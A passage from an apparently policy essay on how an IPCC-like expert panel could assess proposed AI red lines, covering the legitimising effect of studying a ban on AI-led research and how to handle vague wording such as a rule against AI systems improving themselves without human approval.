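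The criticism of the language is fair, and outside reviewers like those who check IPCC drafts might have caught the problem. The charge that the panel ignored the company's responsibility is less fair, since the panel's press release said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The criticism of the choice of incident is stronger. The panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, so a quick study of one prominent case could give a misleading picture of the rest.

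For the hypothetical request, the panel could publish one thorough comparison, then every few months update its figures for the share of research that AI does, the estimates of *r* and the lead of the top companies. The definitions, the list of people affected and the value choices would change more slowly.

### When an assessment makes a line look legitimate

The IPCC helped turn a disputed limit into a normal standard by working out how the world could stay below 1.5°C. A panel that studied a ban on AI-led research could make the ban seem normal too, especially if the panel described enforcement in detail. Including other options would reduce this effect, because the panel would also have to explain how the world might manage without a ban. But this could make unrestricted development look like an ordinary policy choice, which some supporters of a ban would find just as objectionable.

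The panel could reduce the effect by reporting clearly if an option appeared unworkable and by publishing failed attempts to model it. The Special Report's collection of pathways left such attempts out. Some of the effect would remain, and governments should consider that when deciding what to ask. But it is a poor reason to refuse an assessment, because campaigners and companies would still make claims about the consequences of a ban, and nobody would have checked them.

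A capability limit could also make everything just below it look safe, as the 1.5°C limit did for many people. The panel would need to describe the risks above and below any AI limit.

### When a line is too vague to assess

Field and colleagues quote a statement by scientists who met in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Many people could support this statement but might have different rules in mind. For example, a manager could approve a year-long research programme that AI agents then carried out alone. Depending on how the statement is read, that approval would cover every improvement the agents made, or someone would have to approve each one.

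A panel can handle some vagueness in a red line's wording by testing several interpretations, much as the IPCC did with "global average temperature". The IPCC had much more difficulty with its 2000 report on forests, because the definitions affected how much each country had to cut its emissions. The definition of AI research could similarly affect how much a red line burdens each company, because a rule based on computing power would burden some companies more than a rule based on human supervision would.

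The panel should therefore describe the consequences of each definition and leave the choice to governments. The vagueness matters little if every reasonable definition has roughly the same consequences. But if one definition would halt most of today's AI research and another would halt none of it, the panel should tell governments that they have not yet agreed on a red line.
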